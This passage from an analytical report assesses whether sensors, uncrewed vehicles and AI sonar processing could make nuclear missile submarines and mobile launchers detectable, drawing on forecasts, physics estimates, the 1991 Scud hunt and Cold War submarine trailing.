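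The ships and attack submarines that guard missile submarines in a bastion cannot easily do anything else. The bastion also limits which targets the missiles can reach. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, cites a Pentagon map showing that China's JL-3 missile, with a range of about 10,000 km, can reach most of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas. Brookes claims only that it can reach "portions" of the country from protected waters, and CSIS says it cannot reach most of the country. The launch point matters a great deal because China's northern seas are much closer to the United States than the South China Sea is.

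Hunting submarines in a bastion is dangerous and leaves fewer attack submarines to sink ships, strike targets on land and gather intelligence. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, twice as many as now. Asked how he would spend an extra dollar on new capabilities, Seif chose wide-area search sensors, citing the size of the Pacific and the growing number of enemy submarines. He expects China's seabed sensors to make it harder for American submarines to hide at certain chokepoints, but not to make the sea transparent.

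The risk of losing attack submarines doesn't guarantee that the missile submarines in a bastion are safe. A navy willing to lose several attack submarines to prevent a nuclear attack would still send them in. Stefanick nevertheless expects new sensors and uncrewed vehicles to help defenders more than hunters over the next 20 years, because defenders can install, power and repair them close to home.

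### How noisy is China's Type 094?

The Type 094, or Jin class, is China's only missile submarine in regular service. CSIS describes it as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian missile submarines, but gives no measurement or source. If this means 100 times the sound power, the difference is 20 decibels, which would increase detection range tenfold under the simple spreading rule. It is also unclear which Russian boats CSIS means, since Russia operates both its new Borei class and older Cold War boats.

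The main official evidence on the Type 094's noise is a 2009 report by the Office of Naval Intelligence. Kristensen pointed out that the report ranked the Type 094 as noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet missile submarine built more than 30 years earlier. Wu (2011) concluded in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that the Type 094 was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. A study for the Carnegie Endowment (2016) also described its noise level as relatively high.

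A Chinese source from the early 2000s put the Type 094's noise at 120 decibels and claimed that this matched the American Los Angeles-class attack submarine, though not the quieter Ohio-class missile submarine. The 2009 American report contradicts this by ranking the Type 094 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula class, which is about as noisy as the Los Angeles class.

Erickson, of the US Naval War College, gives another reason to doubt the Chinese claim. He expects China's next missile submarine, the Type 096, to be about as quiet as an improved version of the Akula. If the Type 094 were already as quiet as the Los Angeles class, the Type 096 would be little quieter, yet he expects it to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine.

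China has probably made the Type 094 quieter since 2009. Chinese experts say the later Type 094A has a better internal design. The International Institute for Strategic Studies still considers noise a real limitation, according to SlashGear's *US Navy Claims China's Submarine Fleet Could Soon Go All-Nuclear*, which adds that the improved boats have basically the same hull design as before.

James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. This is consistent with the evidence that they are noisier than American submarines. Suppose ten attack submarines search a bastion of 1,000,000 square km at 10 km/h. If each sweeps a strip 10 km wide, the search would take 125 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine. If the target's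 noise widens the strip to 100 km, it would still take more than 12 days, without allowing for false alarms, decoys or losses.

The Type 094 is therefore probably substantially noisier than the best American and Russian boats, but CSIS's figure is too poorly supported to use in a calculation. The noise probably matters most near port, where the hunter already knows where to wait and can follow a louder boat more easily. China usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a single successful trail could expose all the missiles it has at sea.

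The Type 096 could make that trail much harder to maintain. Brookes expects it to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s, with a new missile able to reach large parts of the United States from protected waters. Mike Studeman, a former head of American naval intelligence, says analysts consider the design world-class and suspect that Russia helped with the quieting (*Testimony of Mike Studeman*, 2026). He thinks Russia may be sharing only technology one or two generations behind its best. At the March hearing, Brookes projected that by the early 2040s China would have ten missile submarines able to threaten the United States from its bastions.

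## Assessments of new sensors and AI in submarine detection

American missile submarines are hard to find largely because a searcher using ordinary sonar would need years to cover the ocean they patrol. They would lose that protection if an adversary built a sensor with a much longer range, or could afford to fill the ocean with short-range ones. Analysts who expect this say the oceans will become "transparent."

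The best-known prediction that the oceans will become transparent comes from a team led from the Australian National University. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) concluded that this would probably happen by the 2050s, meaning that sensors would observe the water finely enough to detect large, unusual objects such as submarines. It also concluded that submarine designers might be unable to prevent this.

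### How the Australian team reached 80 percent

The team imagined a dense network of satellites, aircraft, ships, underwater vehicles and seabed instruments. Computers would combine the readings and compare them with a detailed model of the ocean, so that a submarine would show up as an anomaly.

At a workshop in May 2019, the team chose ten developments that it thought would determine whether such a mesh could work, including better batteries, underwater communication, new kinds of sensor and improvements in hiding submarines. It gave each a starting 50 percent chance of advancing far enough. The team then judged how strongly each would influence the others, giving 90 percent to fast-moving fields such as computing and 75 percent to steadier ones such as batteries. It also drew opinions from 16 publications, weighted by reliability. Intelfuze, a program written for intelligence analysts,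 combined these judgements using subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that also records how uncertain each probability is.

| Assumptions | Probability that the oceans become transparent | Certainty of that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten developments count | 80% | 79% |
| The searcher has no geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| Submarines get no better at hiding | 88% | 77% |
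| Both of these | 83% | 65% |

Williams (2020), a co-author describing the method in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, calls the model "inherently subjective" and expects new evidence to change it. The team's evidence was also one-sided. Of the 26 opinions on developments that would help a searcher, 23 put the chance of sufficient progress at 90 percent and the other three at 65 percent. A single 2015 report by Bryan Clark, an American naval analyst, supplied opinions on eight of the ten developments, including the only opinion on batteries. The team also treated a study of shark DNA in sea water as grounds for a 90 percent chance that new sensors would detect the next generation of quiet submarines.

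The finding that submarine designers cannot keep up depends on the same judgements. Nine of the developments in the model help the searcher and only one helps the submarine, so it is unsurprising that removing that one raised the probability by just eight percentage points.

The model also treats each development as improving the odds, but a working mesh would need several of them at once. Suppose it needs adequate vehicles, batteries, communications, sensors and a way to integrate them. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of being good enough, there is a 59 percent chance that all five are. At 75 percent each, the chance falls to 24 percent.

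Later forecasts give an earlier date for transparent oceans. Asia Times reports that the British engineer David Stupples expects them by the mid-2030s. An article from City St George's, University of London, argues that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are already making it harder for submarines to rely on silence. The Guardian noted in 2025 that most announcements of new detection technology came from China and that many were speculative.

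### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to an eighth. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1 km, which is enough for an aircraft to confirm a submarine that sonar has already located but too short to search an ocean.

Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms or other tiny systems, and can be extremely sensitive. Some proponents claim these sensors could detect a missile submarine 6 km away. At that distance the submarine's magnetic signal is 216 times weaker than at 1 km, while natural variations in the field are just as strong.

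The claimed 6 km detection range would matter if it were true, because aircraft could search large areas quickly. Fifty aircraft flying at 400 km/h and sweeping strips 12 km wide would have a 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine in 1 million square km within about 13 hours. They would need about 16 days of continuous flying to have the same chance in 30 million square km. These estimates assume that the sensor works on a moving aircraft and produces no false alarms, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. Stefanick also points out that a more sensitive detector is easier to fool, since a decoy has to imitate only a very faint distortion.

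Two related signals, electric and gravitational, are less promising. Different metals in the hull create an electric field in the water, but a sensor can separate it from natural noise only within tens of metres, a range useful for triggering a mine. A submarine also slightly alters local gravity, but ships and aircraft measure gravity at a resolution of 1 to 10 km, too coarse to distinguish a submarine from a ridge of sand on the seabed.

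A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which mixes layers of water with different temperatures and salinities. Some of this disturbance can reach the surface well behind the boat and change the small waves that reflect radar. A radar satellite can look for this pattern through cloud and at night. American and Soviet scientists worked on this method from the 1970s. In a later Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, radar could detect a wake in favourable conditions, but the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could detect them reliably without too many false alarms.

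Lidar uses laser pulses where radar uses radio waves. Blue-green light penetrates sea water better than other colours, but the water still absorbs and scatters it. If the light halves in strength every 20 metres, a pulse that goes down 100 metres and back retains about a thousandth of its strength. A pulse that goes down 500 metres and back, the reported target depth of a Chinese project, retains about a million-billionth.

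Even a shallow laser search from orbit would be demanding. Stefanick estimates that each pulse would need about 1 joule of energy, and that a satellite moving at 7 km per second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times. That would take a 2-kilowatt laser, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, one beam would take 165 days to scan 1,000,000 square km, even if the satellite were always overhead. Cloud would also block much of the scan, since it covers between half and nearly four fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average.

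### Seabed arrays and active sonar

Sound remains the longest-range signal. A seabed array is a line of microphones connected to shore by a cable that carries power out and data back. Fibre-optic cables can also act as microphones. Equipment at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and passing sound stretches the glass slightly, which changes the reflected light. Cables already cross many seas, so this could add a great many listening points cheaply. But a quiet submarine is much fainter than a ship, and a cable can't move closer to a suspicious sound.

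Low-frequency active sonar can detect quiet submarines because it relies on echoes of its own pulses rather than on the noise a submarine makes. Sea water absorbs low frequencies less than high ones, so the pulses travel farther, and the coatings that submarines use to absorb sonar work less well against them. But the sound has to travel to the submarine and back. If it spreads evenly in all directions, the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the range takes 16 times the power. Shallow seas add echoes from the bottom and the surface. Stefanick gives a range of 3.5 to 5 km for a sonar operating at 10 kilohertz in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the depth of the equipment. Lower frequencies should reach farther, but they would also reveal the transmitter's position over a wide area.

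The table shows the number of sensors needed to watch 1,000,000 square km continuously, assuming that each covers a circle and the circles do not overlap. The figure for electric fields is based on an assumed range of 50 metres.

| Sensor | Range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field | tens of metres | about 127 million |
| Magnetic field | 1 km | about 318,000 |
| Quantum magnetometer, as claimed | 6 km | about 8,800 |
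| Active sonar, Yellow Sea | 3.5–5 km | about 13,000–26,000 |
| Seabed array, slow submarine | 5–63 km | about 80–13,000 |

Only the best result for a seabed array, the top of the Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, gives a number that a navy could plausibly install and maintain.

### Fleets of uncrewed submarine hunters

Uncrewed vehicles could carry sensors into the open ocean, and a navy could buy many of them for the price of a submarine. Each would run out of energy long before a missile submarine finished its patrol, so one vehicle would have to hand the target over to the next. The navy would not know in advance where the handover would happen, because the submarine's crew chooses its route.

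Stefanick calculated that such a relay would need about 100,000 vehicles to cover a patrol area of 10 million square km, plus more in transit and under repair. This assumes that the vehicles can signal each other over 10 km, so one must wait at every point of a grid with 10 km spacing. A signalling range of 20 km would cut the number to 25,000, but the submarine could hear the louder signals more easily. Quieter signals that carried 5 km would raise it to 400,000.

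Uncrewed underwater vehicles also have limited endurance. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large vehicle with a new hydrogen-oxygen power source could travel 2,780 km in about 12 days at 9.3 km/h, but only 560 km at 19 km/h. A diesel engine would extend the range but make far more noise. A small reactor would need the same quietening as a submarine's, and the vehicle would start to cost as much as a submarine. Better AI could help a vehicle navigate, avoid fishing nets and follow a faint sound without a crew, but it would not give the vehicle more energy or let it communicate silently.

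The United States has made slow progress on large underwater vehicles. According to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, the Navy's extra-large Orca is about five years late, and Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says the country has no major operational programme for such vehicles. China paraded two extra-large types, the HSU100 and the AJX002, in September 2025. Jones cautions that outsiders cannot tell whether these are operational or "a form of misdirection".

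### What neural networks add to passive sonar

A neural network may recognise a faint sound that older software or a tired operator would miss, but only if the sound reaches the microphone. The first step in analysing a recording is usually to cut it into short pieces and measure how much energy each contains at different frequencies. These measurements, placed side by side, form an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

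Different parts of a vessel leave different marks on the image. *Graph Embedding with Mel-spectrograms for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) lists a continuous background spread over many frequencies, strong narrow lines, and a regular rise and fall in the noise, called modulation. Rotating machinery tends to produce the lines, while propeller blades produce much of the modulation. Training adjusts the network on thousands of labelled images until it can predict the label from the pattern. The network then assigns each new sound a probability for each type of vessel.

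Published studies of this task report high accuracy. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) describes a network trained on human speech and then adapted to ship recordings. The network correctly classified more than 99 percent of recordings in two datasets and 96.67 percent in an environment not included in its training.

These scores are weak evidence of how far away a network could detect a missile submarine. The widely used public datasets, ShipsEar and DeepShip, consist mainly of vessel noise, and the main task is to tell one type of vessel from another. A submarine hunter first has to decide whether a faint sound comes from a vessel. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) notes that noise can hide the weak tones on which recognition depends, and Stefanick reports that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal gets fainter.

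Submarines are so rare that even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If a network misclassified 3.33 percent of ordinary vessels as submarines, it would raise about 33 false alarms for every 1,000 such vessels. A network also may not learn to recognize rare types, because it can score well overall without doing so. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) reduces this problem by giving errors on rare types more weight in training, but this method still requires some examples of those types.

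Recordings of missile submarines are extremely scarce outside navies. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which concerns sonar images rather than passive listening, attributes the slow growth of underwater datasets to cost and military secrecy. It also reports that detectors trained only on simulated data often do poorly on real data. Navies have better archives than university researchers, so the public tests may understate how well the United States can detect submarines it has recorded for years. The US archive will contain little on China's Type 096 until that submarine goes to sea.

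A large archive can also fail to match current conditions, because the same submarine sounds different in another season or sea. *ONCship* (2026) argues that a bigger neural network cannot make up for training data that covers too few acoustic conditions. One remedy is to train the network on general patterns in huge unlabelled archives of ocean sound, then finish training it on the few labelled recordings. The warming simulated in *Climate Change and Military Power* would make the problem harder.

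The US Navy is trying to shorten the time it takes to train sonar software on a new sound. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that helicopters dropped sonar buoys at an exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets. The company says that a crew using SensorMAX can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and that retraining the system on a new sound takes under five minutes. An operator must first identify and label the sound. The company gave no figures for detection range or false alarms.

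### How much a better algorithm would change the search

In the most recent broad review, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and that the advances it brings are "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. He limits this conclusion to forces that are survivable now, so it is less reassuring about China's noisier submarines than about American ones.

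Stefanick's search example illustrates the possible effect of an evolutionary gain in detection. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each known to be in a separate region of 600,000 square km. The attack submarines detect anything within 10 km, nobody interferes with them, and there are no false alarms. The table adds two hypothetical improvements in signal processing and assumes that sound spreads evenly in all directions.

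| Gain from better processing | Detection range | Time for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all five in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | about 180 days | about 10% |
| 3 decibels | 14 km | about 127 days | about 23% |
| 10 decibels | 32 km | about 57 days | about 78% |

A detection gain of 3 decibels, which halves the signal strength needed, would help find submarines but would not make a sudden strike feasible. A gain of 10 decibels would seriously threaten submarines in a long war. Published tests measure classification accuracy rather than detection gain, so they don't show which figure is closer to what navies will achieve. Stefanick finds that the most successful neural networks work alongside conventional signal processing and knowledge of ocean physics. He also says that nobody has published a comprehensive analysis of how well they perform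 as noise and conditions change.

Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that, "for now", physics keeps the seas far from transparent. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, Jones and co-author David Victor argue that physics severely limits underwater "kill webs", networks of AI-connected sensors and weapons. Radio barely penetrates the sea, and sound carries little data and can reveal the sender, so a network that depends on constant communication is much harder to build below the surface than above it. The conclusion could change if AI-assisted research eventually produces a sensor that none of these reviews considered.

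The reviews also don't extend as far into the future as the Australian team's forecast. Stefanick is confident about roughly the 20 years from 2025, while the Australian forecast is for the 2050s, so both could be right. Stupples's date of the mid-2030s falls within Stefanick's period and directly contradicts his view.

### Combined sensors, ports and straits

The better argument for transparent oceans is that weak signals from several sensors become convincing in combination. Suppose a sensor raises an alert for half of the patches of sea that contain a submarine and for 1 percent of those that don't. One alert multiplies the odds that a submarine is there by 50, and alerts from three independent sensors of this kind over the same patch multiply them by 125,000. An AI system could make such comparisons across a whole ocean faster than any human staff could.

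Combining sensors works only if they observe the same submarine at nearly the same time and their errors are independent. A magnetic sensor with a range of 1 km will rarely be close enough to confirm a faint sound picked up 30 km away. A fishing boat can trigger sonar, radar and magnetic detectors together. Requiring all three sensors to agree would also miss seven submarines out of eight. Combining sensors is most useful where they are packed closely together, which is practical in a strait or near a port.

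In 2010 China completed a fibre-optic listening array connected to the shore, and in 2017 state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network, from the seabed to space, meant to track submarines continuously over large areas. At an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks in real time. Jones told Newsweek that China was also mapping the seabed of the Western Pacific on a huge scale, which helps with planning undersea warfare. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) calls the growth of China's undersea forces arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

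Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that this would take many connected layers of active and passive sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how the targets sound. Even if the claim were true, 14 submarines that each independently had a 5 percent chance of surviving would have about an even chance that at least one survived. The network that China is building puts American attack submarines at risk, but American missile submarines do not need to enter those waters.

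Ports and straits are a more general weakness, because submarines must pass through these known locations however large the ocean beyond. Satellites can detect a submarine on the surface as it leaves its base, and sensors across the Miyako Strait or in the Norwegian Sea can detect one heading for open water.

A line of sensors gives the attacker one position rather than a track, and the area where the submarine could be soon becomes too large to search. The attacker would need an attack submarine or aircraft nearby to take over tracking, or mines that made tracking unnecessary. Stefanick acknowledges that uncrewed vehicles could lay remote-controlled mines along the routes out of a port, and that these would be hard to find and remove. Such an attack could cripple a fleet trying to disperse in a crisis, but it would not affect submarines that had already left port.

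### Why the same sensors help the defender near home

Stefanick expects new detection technology to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them, mainly because sensors are easier to power, connect and repair near the defender's own coast. An attacker has to move equipment thousands of kilometres, keep it hidden and send its data back.

Russia's Harmony system combines active and passive seabed sensors, and submarines can place parts of it where the navy needs them. A related fixed sonar, deployed in 2016, extended up to 160 km from the coast. Searching a bastion could take an attack submarine months, and systems like these make it more dangerous to stay that long. Radar drones could add to the danger by detecting wakes, which are easiest to see when a submarine travels fast and near the surface. An attack submarine may have to do both to follow its target in the shallow Yellow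 Sea.

Uncrewed vehicles favour the defender for similar reasons. The defender's vehicles can patrol fixed routes close to recharging stations, check the seabed for mines and use active sonar without trying to stay hidden. Stefanick thinks that for roughly the same money, China could keep far more vehicles protecting its submarines than the United States could keep hunting those submarines.

AI may add to the advantage that fixed sensors give their owner over an intruder. A fixed sensor records the same stretch of sea all year, and its owner knows which friendly ships and submarines passed by, so the owner has the varied, labelled recordings that neural networks need. An intruder has to rely on recordings from earlier visits.

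The defender can also corrupt the attacker's data. Noise transmitters can drown out faint sounds. The real echoes that a lidar satellite detects are so faint that weak lasers at the surface could create false ones. Jamming can hide a wake from radar or create false wakes, though convincing fakes require precise knowledge of the satellite's position. A submarine can in principle measure an incoming sonar pulse and transmit a wave that cancels part of its echo. Two RAND researchers have suggested that deception could be the most important military use of generative AI. Stefanick expects a smaller effect under water, where a looped recording already makes a decent decoy.

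Attackers can use deception as well. Clark and Walton, in a Hudson Institute report on how American submarines could fight their way into bastions, propose sending uncrewed vehicles with the submarines to jam and distract the defences. They would adapt existing vehicles because specially designed ones may take a decade or more, and they think most of their proposals could be ready within five years. An attacker could also cut cables or bomb the shore stations that collect the data. That might work in a long conventional war, but doing it before a surprise disarming strike would warn the victim.

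The defender's advantage is probably real, but it begins only once a submarine is at sea, and most of China's are normally in port.

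## The record of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War

States have rarely hunted mobile launchers or missile submarines seriously, and the two best-documented cases seem to contradict each other. In 1991, a US-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq but could not find a few dozen missile launchers. During the Cold War, the US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines in the open ocean, sometimes for an entire patrol.

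### The hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers

The coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991 to force its army out of Kuwait. The next day, Iraq started firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, from mobile launchers. It fired 40 at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1996).

Iraqi engineers had doubled the Scud's range to about 600 km by adding fuel and shrinking the warhead. The missile was so inaccurate that American commanders considered it militarily insignificant, but Arab states might have left the coalition if Israel had retaliated for Scud attacks. Senior officers later admitted that they had underestimated this political effect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, and commanders did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the campaign.

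By the start of the war, the launchers were hard to find. Iraq had probably moved most of them out of their bases by the end of August 1990, almost five months earlier. American analysts noticed vehicles disappearing but reported each case as an isolated change, so planners did not recognise a general dispersal. On the first night, coalition aircraft bombed fixed launch sites in western Iraq that the Iraqis never used.

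The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) counted about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Nearly half of all the strikes hit fixed sites, or culverts and overpasses where a launcher might hide, and about 30 percent hit factories and other facilities. About 1,000 more patrol flights found no launcher and bombed something else. These patrols largely explain the higher total of 2,493 flights that *Scud War, Round Two* gives in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

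Iraq fired more than 80 percent of its missiles at night, when the flame was visible from far away. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but could locate a target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. The launchers drove off within minutes, and the aircraft's radar and infrared sensors could not reliably distinguish them from lorries.

In a trial in late 1990, the Air Force sent several types of strike aircraft to find a real Scud launcher at night. The crews had its exact coordinates, but the launcher was still "virtually impossible to find", especially with the missile lowered.

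In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 Iraqi mobile Scud launchers, and American special forces claimed another nine to eleven. Before the war, US intelligence had put Iraq's total in the mid-thirties. United Nations inspectors later accounted for 19 surviving launchers. If Iraq started with 36, the coalition destroyed at most 17, and fewer if Iraq hid any from the inspectors. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any, but did not rule out a handful.

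Many of the claimed kills were probably decoys. Inspectors reported that the best Iraqi decoys looked real to someone standing more than 25 yards away. Others were ordinary vehicles. At a press conference on 30 January, the American command showed video of an attack on what it said were mobile launchers, but the survey concluded they were probably fuel trucks. A later U.S. Department of Defense paper repeats the judgement that most, and possibly all, of the 100 launchers reported hit were decoys or other objects.

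### What the hunt suppressed

Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week of the war (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day). Its average over the whole war was about 35 percent below its rate in 1988, when it bombarded Iranian cities and no aircraft were hunting its launchers. According to the survey, the hunt plausibly caused some of the decline, because crews who have to keep hiding can fire less often. The survey had no access to Iraqi records, however, so it could not establish how many missiles Iraq would have fired without the hunt.

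The hunt may also have made it harder for Iraq to fire the large salvos that could have overwhelmed the American Patriot interceptors. But the Iraqis adapted. Launches declined until the fourth week and then increased, and in the last eight days Iraq fired about as many missiles as in the second week.

British special forces began searching western Iraq around 20 January, and American teams joined them on 7 February. Air strikes took 50 minutes or more to arrive after a British team identified a target, so some teams attacked vehicles themselves. In RAND's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, Rosenau (2001) compares the west, where Iraq launched its missiles at Israel, with the south, where there were too many Iraqi troops for the teams to operate. After the first week, Iraq fired at about the same rate from both areas, which suggests the teams did little to reduce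 the launches. They did help convince Israel that the coalition was taking the threat seriously, and Israel stayed out of the war.

Reducing the launch rate by two thirds was useful against conventional missiles, but a disarming strike would have to prevent nearly all launches. On 25 February, after the coalition had been hunting launchers for more than five weeks, a single Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

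### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the Scud hunt has misled analysts about how hard it is to find hidden nuclear weapons. They claim that U.S. intelligence was much better than outside experts believed, though not that the United States could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union.

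In the 1950s the United States was better able to locate Soviet bomber bases than most strategists at RAND thought. American intelligence had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Spy planes added photographs, and from 1960 satellites could photograph the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts with access to the secret intelligence, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences.

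At sea, the United States had a geographical advantage. The first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so those based in the north-western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. A network of seabed microphones called SOSUS could detect the submarines from hundreds of miles away. The network gave only a rough position, which an attack submarine or patrol aircraft then used to find the boat.

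The 2003 edition of Owen Cote's *The Third Battle* describes how the Navy made such trails routine. Its submarines recorded the sound of each class of Soviet boat, and often of individual boats. Computers of the time could process only a limited number of frequencies, so operators needed to know in advance which ones to look for. A new class of attack submarine had a large bow sonar with a wider view, which made it easier to follow a Soviet boat from behind without being heard. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again quickly. The trails were close enough that American submarines collided with their targets at least three times in 1970.

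Both sides seem to have assumed that Soviet missile submarines still in port when a war began would never get within range of the United States, because the Americans would destroy them at their piers or as they tried to pass the anti-submarine barriers. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Navy therefore had a plausible plan against most of the Soviet missile submarine force. But by then the Soviet Union had built many more missile silos and could launch within minutes in a crisis, so destroying the submarines would not have disarmed it.

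Even with the submarines, the Navy could follow some boats for a whole patrol and still not know where every boat was when the order to attack arrived. If ten were at sea and the Navy was in contact with each of them 90 percent of the time, it would be in contact with all ten only about 35 percent of the time, assuming the interruptions were independent.

Delta-class submarines, which entered service in the 1970s, were much harder to track. Their longer-range missiles could reach the United States from bastions near the Soviet coast, so the submarines did not have to cross the barriers. The shallow water there also prevented SOSUS from hearing them at long range. The U.S. Navy responded by towing very long microphone arrays behind ships, using temporary arrays that it could lay quickly, and trailing submarines from outside Soviet ports.

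Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines, could tell which were in port, and had attack submarines following those at sea. His testimony is strong, but he claimed only that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarine force, not that it could destroy every boat. In a crisis, the Soviet navy would also have tried to send more submarines to sea, and the U.S. Navy would have needed another attack submarine to follow each one.

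### Listening for Soviet mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1985. That July, President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme to develop ways of attacking mobile targets. According to an official history by the National Security Agency, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Even with a 75 percent success rate, an attack on 100 launchers would have left 25.

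Analysts could use intercepted radio signals to locate the transmitter, though satellites alone could do this only to within an area several kilometres across. They could also read the messages. If a crew regularly reported reaching a numbered location, and photographs showed where the launcher was at the time, the next report of that number would reveal the launcher's exact position. Mobile missiles also travel with command, fuel, supply and security vehicles, whose crews may talk to each other by radio.

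The second method is more valuable, because a rough position soon goes out of date. Air Force studies in 1988 suggested that ten Minuteman missiles could receive new targets in under 12 minutes. If the flight took another 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could go 28 km before the warheads arrived. In open country, a barrage would then take about 95 warheads of 100 kilotons each, by the formula Li used for China. If the launcher had parked at a site the Americans had already mapped, one or two warheads might be enough.

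The United States also planned a stealthy drone that would fly over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. It was extremely expensive, and the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

The evidence for these efforts varies a great deal in quality, as the table shows.

| Claim by Long and Green | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The government made attacking mobile missiles an urgent priority in 1985 | Declassified presidential directive |
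| The goal was to destroy at least 50–75% of the force | Declassified NSA history |
| Attack submarines routinely trailed Soviet missile submarines | Published histories of submarine operations |
| The Pacific Fleet knew where Soviet submarines were in the mid-1980s | Jeremiah's later recollection |
| The Navy tapped Soviet undersea cables and learned about patrols | A published account of submarine espionage, which the government has not confirmed |
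| Intercepts revealed the location of the rail-mobile SS-24 missile | A Russian officer citing Western press reports, and an intelligence historian |
| The same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25 | Inference |

The declassified documents show what the government wanted, but not whether it succeeded. The NSA history devotes two pages to the agency's work against mobile missiles, but censors removed all the text on those pages from the released version. Long and Green infer success partly from signs that the agency was breaking other Soviet codes at the time. Their inference is reasonable, but it does not show how many launchers the United States could locate on a given day.

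### Is the Scud hunt a poor guide?

Long and Green give five reasons why the Scud hunt is weak evidence about a nuclear strike. The most convincing is that the United States had not studied the Scud force for years beforehand. The U.S. Air Force survey supports this, reporting that the United States had not identified the launch sites and hiding places before the war. By contrast, analysts had years to learn where Soviet missile crews went and how they behaved. But the Iraqi case shows that watching bases is not enough, since analysts saw vehicles leaving for months without understanding what it meant.

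Long and Green also argue that Iraq controlled its launchers through telephone lines and couriers, which left the United States almost no communications to intercept. They think a nuclear state would be unlikely to accept such slow communications, because an order to fire might never reach its missiles. Whether a state would accept them depends on how quickly it wants to retaliate. Chinese crews have practised launching on the eighth day after an attack, and a force that can wait that long needs radio less. Long and Green point out that waiting would also give the attacker more time to search.

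The aircraft over Iraq carried conventional bombs, which must land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead to destroy it. Nuclear warheads would have made it easier to destroy a launcher that had just fired, but the launcher's missile was already in the air by then. The coalition almost never found launchers before they fired, and a more powerful weapon would not have changed that.

An SS-25 and its launcher weigh about 105 tonnes, compared with 40 for a Scud and its launcher, so the SS-25 is easier to see and can use fewer roads. China's DF-31A is about as heavy as the SS-25.

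Their last reason is that the stakes were lower in 1991. Coalition aircraft usually flew above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas rather than directly over them. Crews trying to prevent a nuclear attack would have taken more risks. Flying lower might have helped, but the crews in the 1990 trial, who faced no enemy fire and knew exactly where to look, still had great trouble finding the launcher. A defender with nuclear weapons at stake would also try harder to hide them.

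Long and Green add that the technology of 1991 is out of date. Since then the United States has developed the RQ-170 stealth drone, ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and a system that quickly combines intercepts from ground stations, aircraft and satellites. They say the RQ-170 has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. They claim only that careful route planning might let it through Russian and Chinese air defences.

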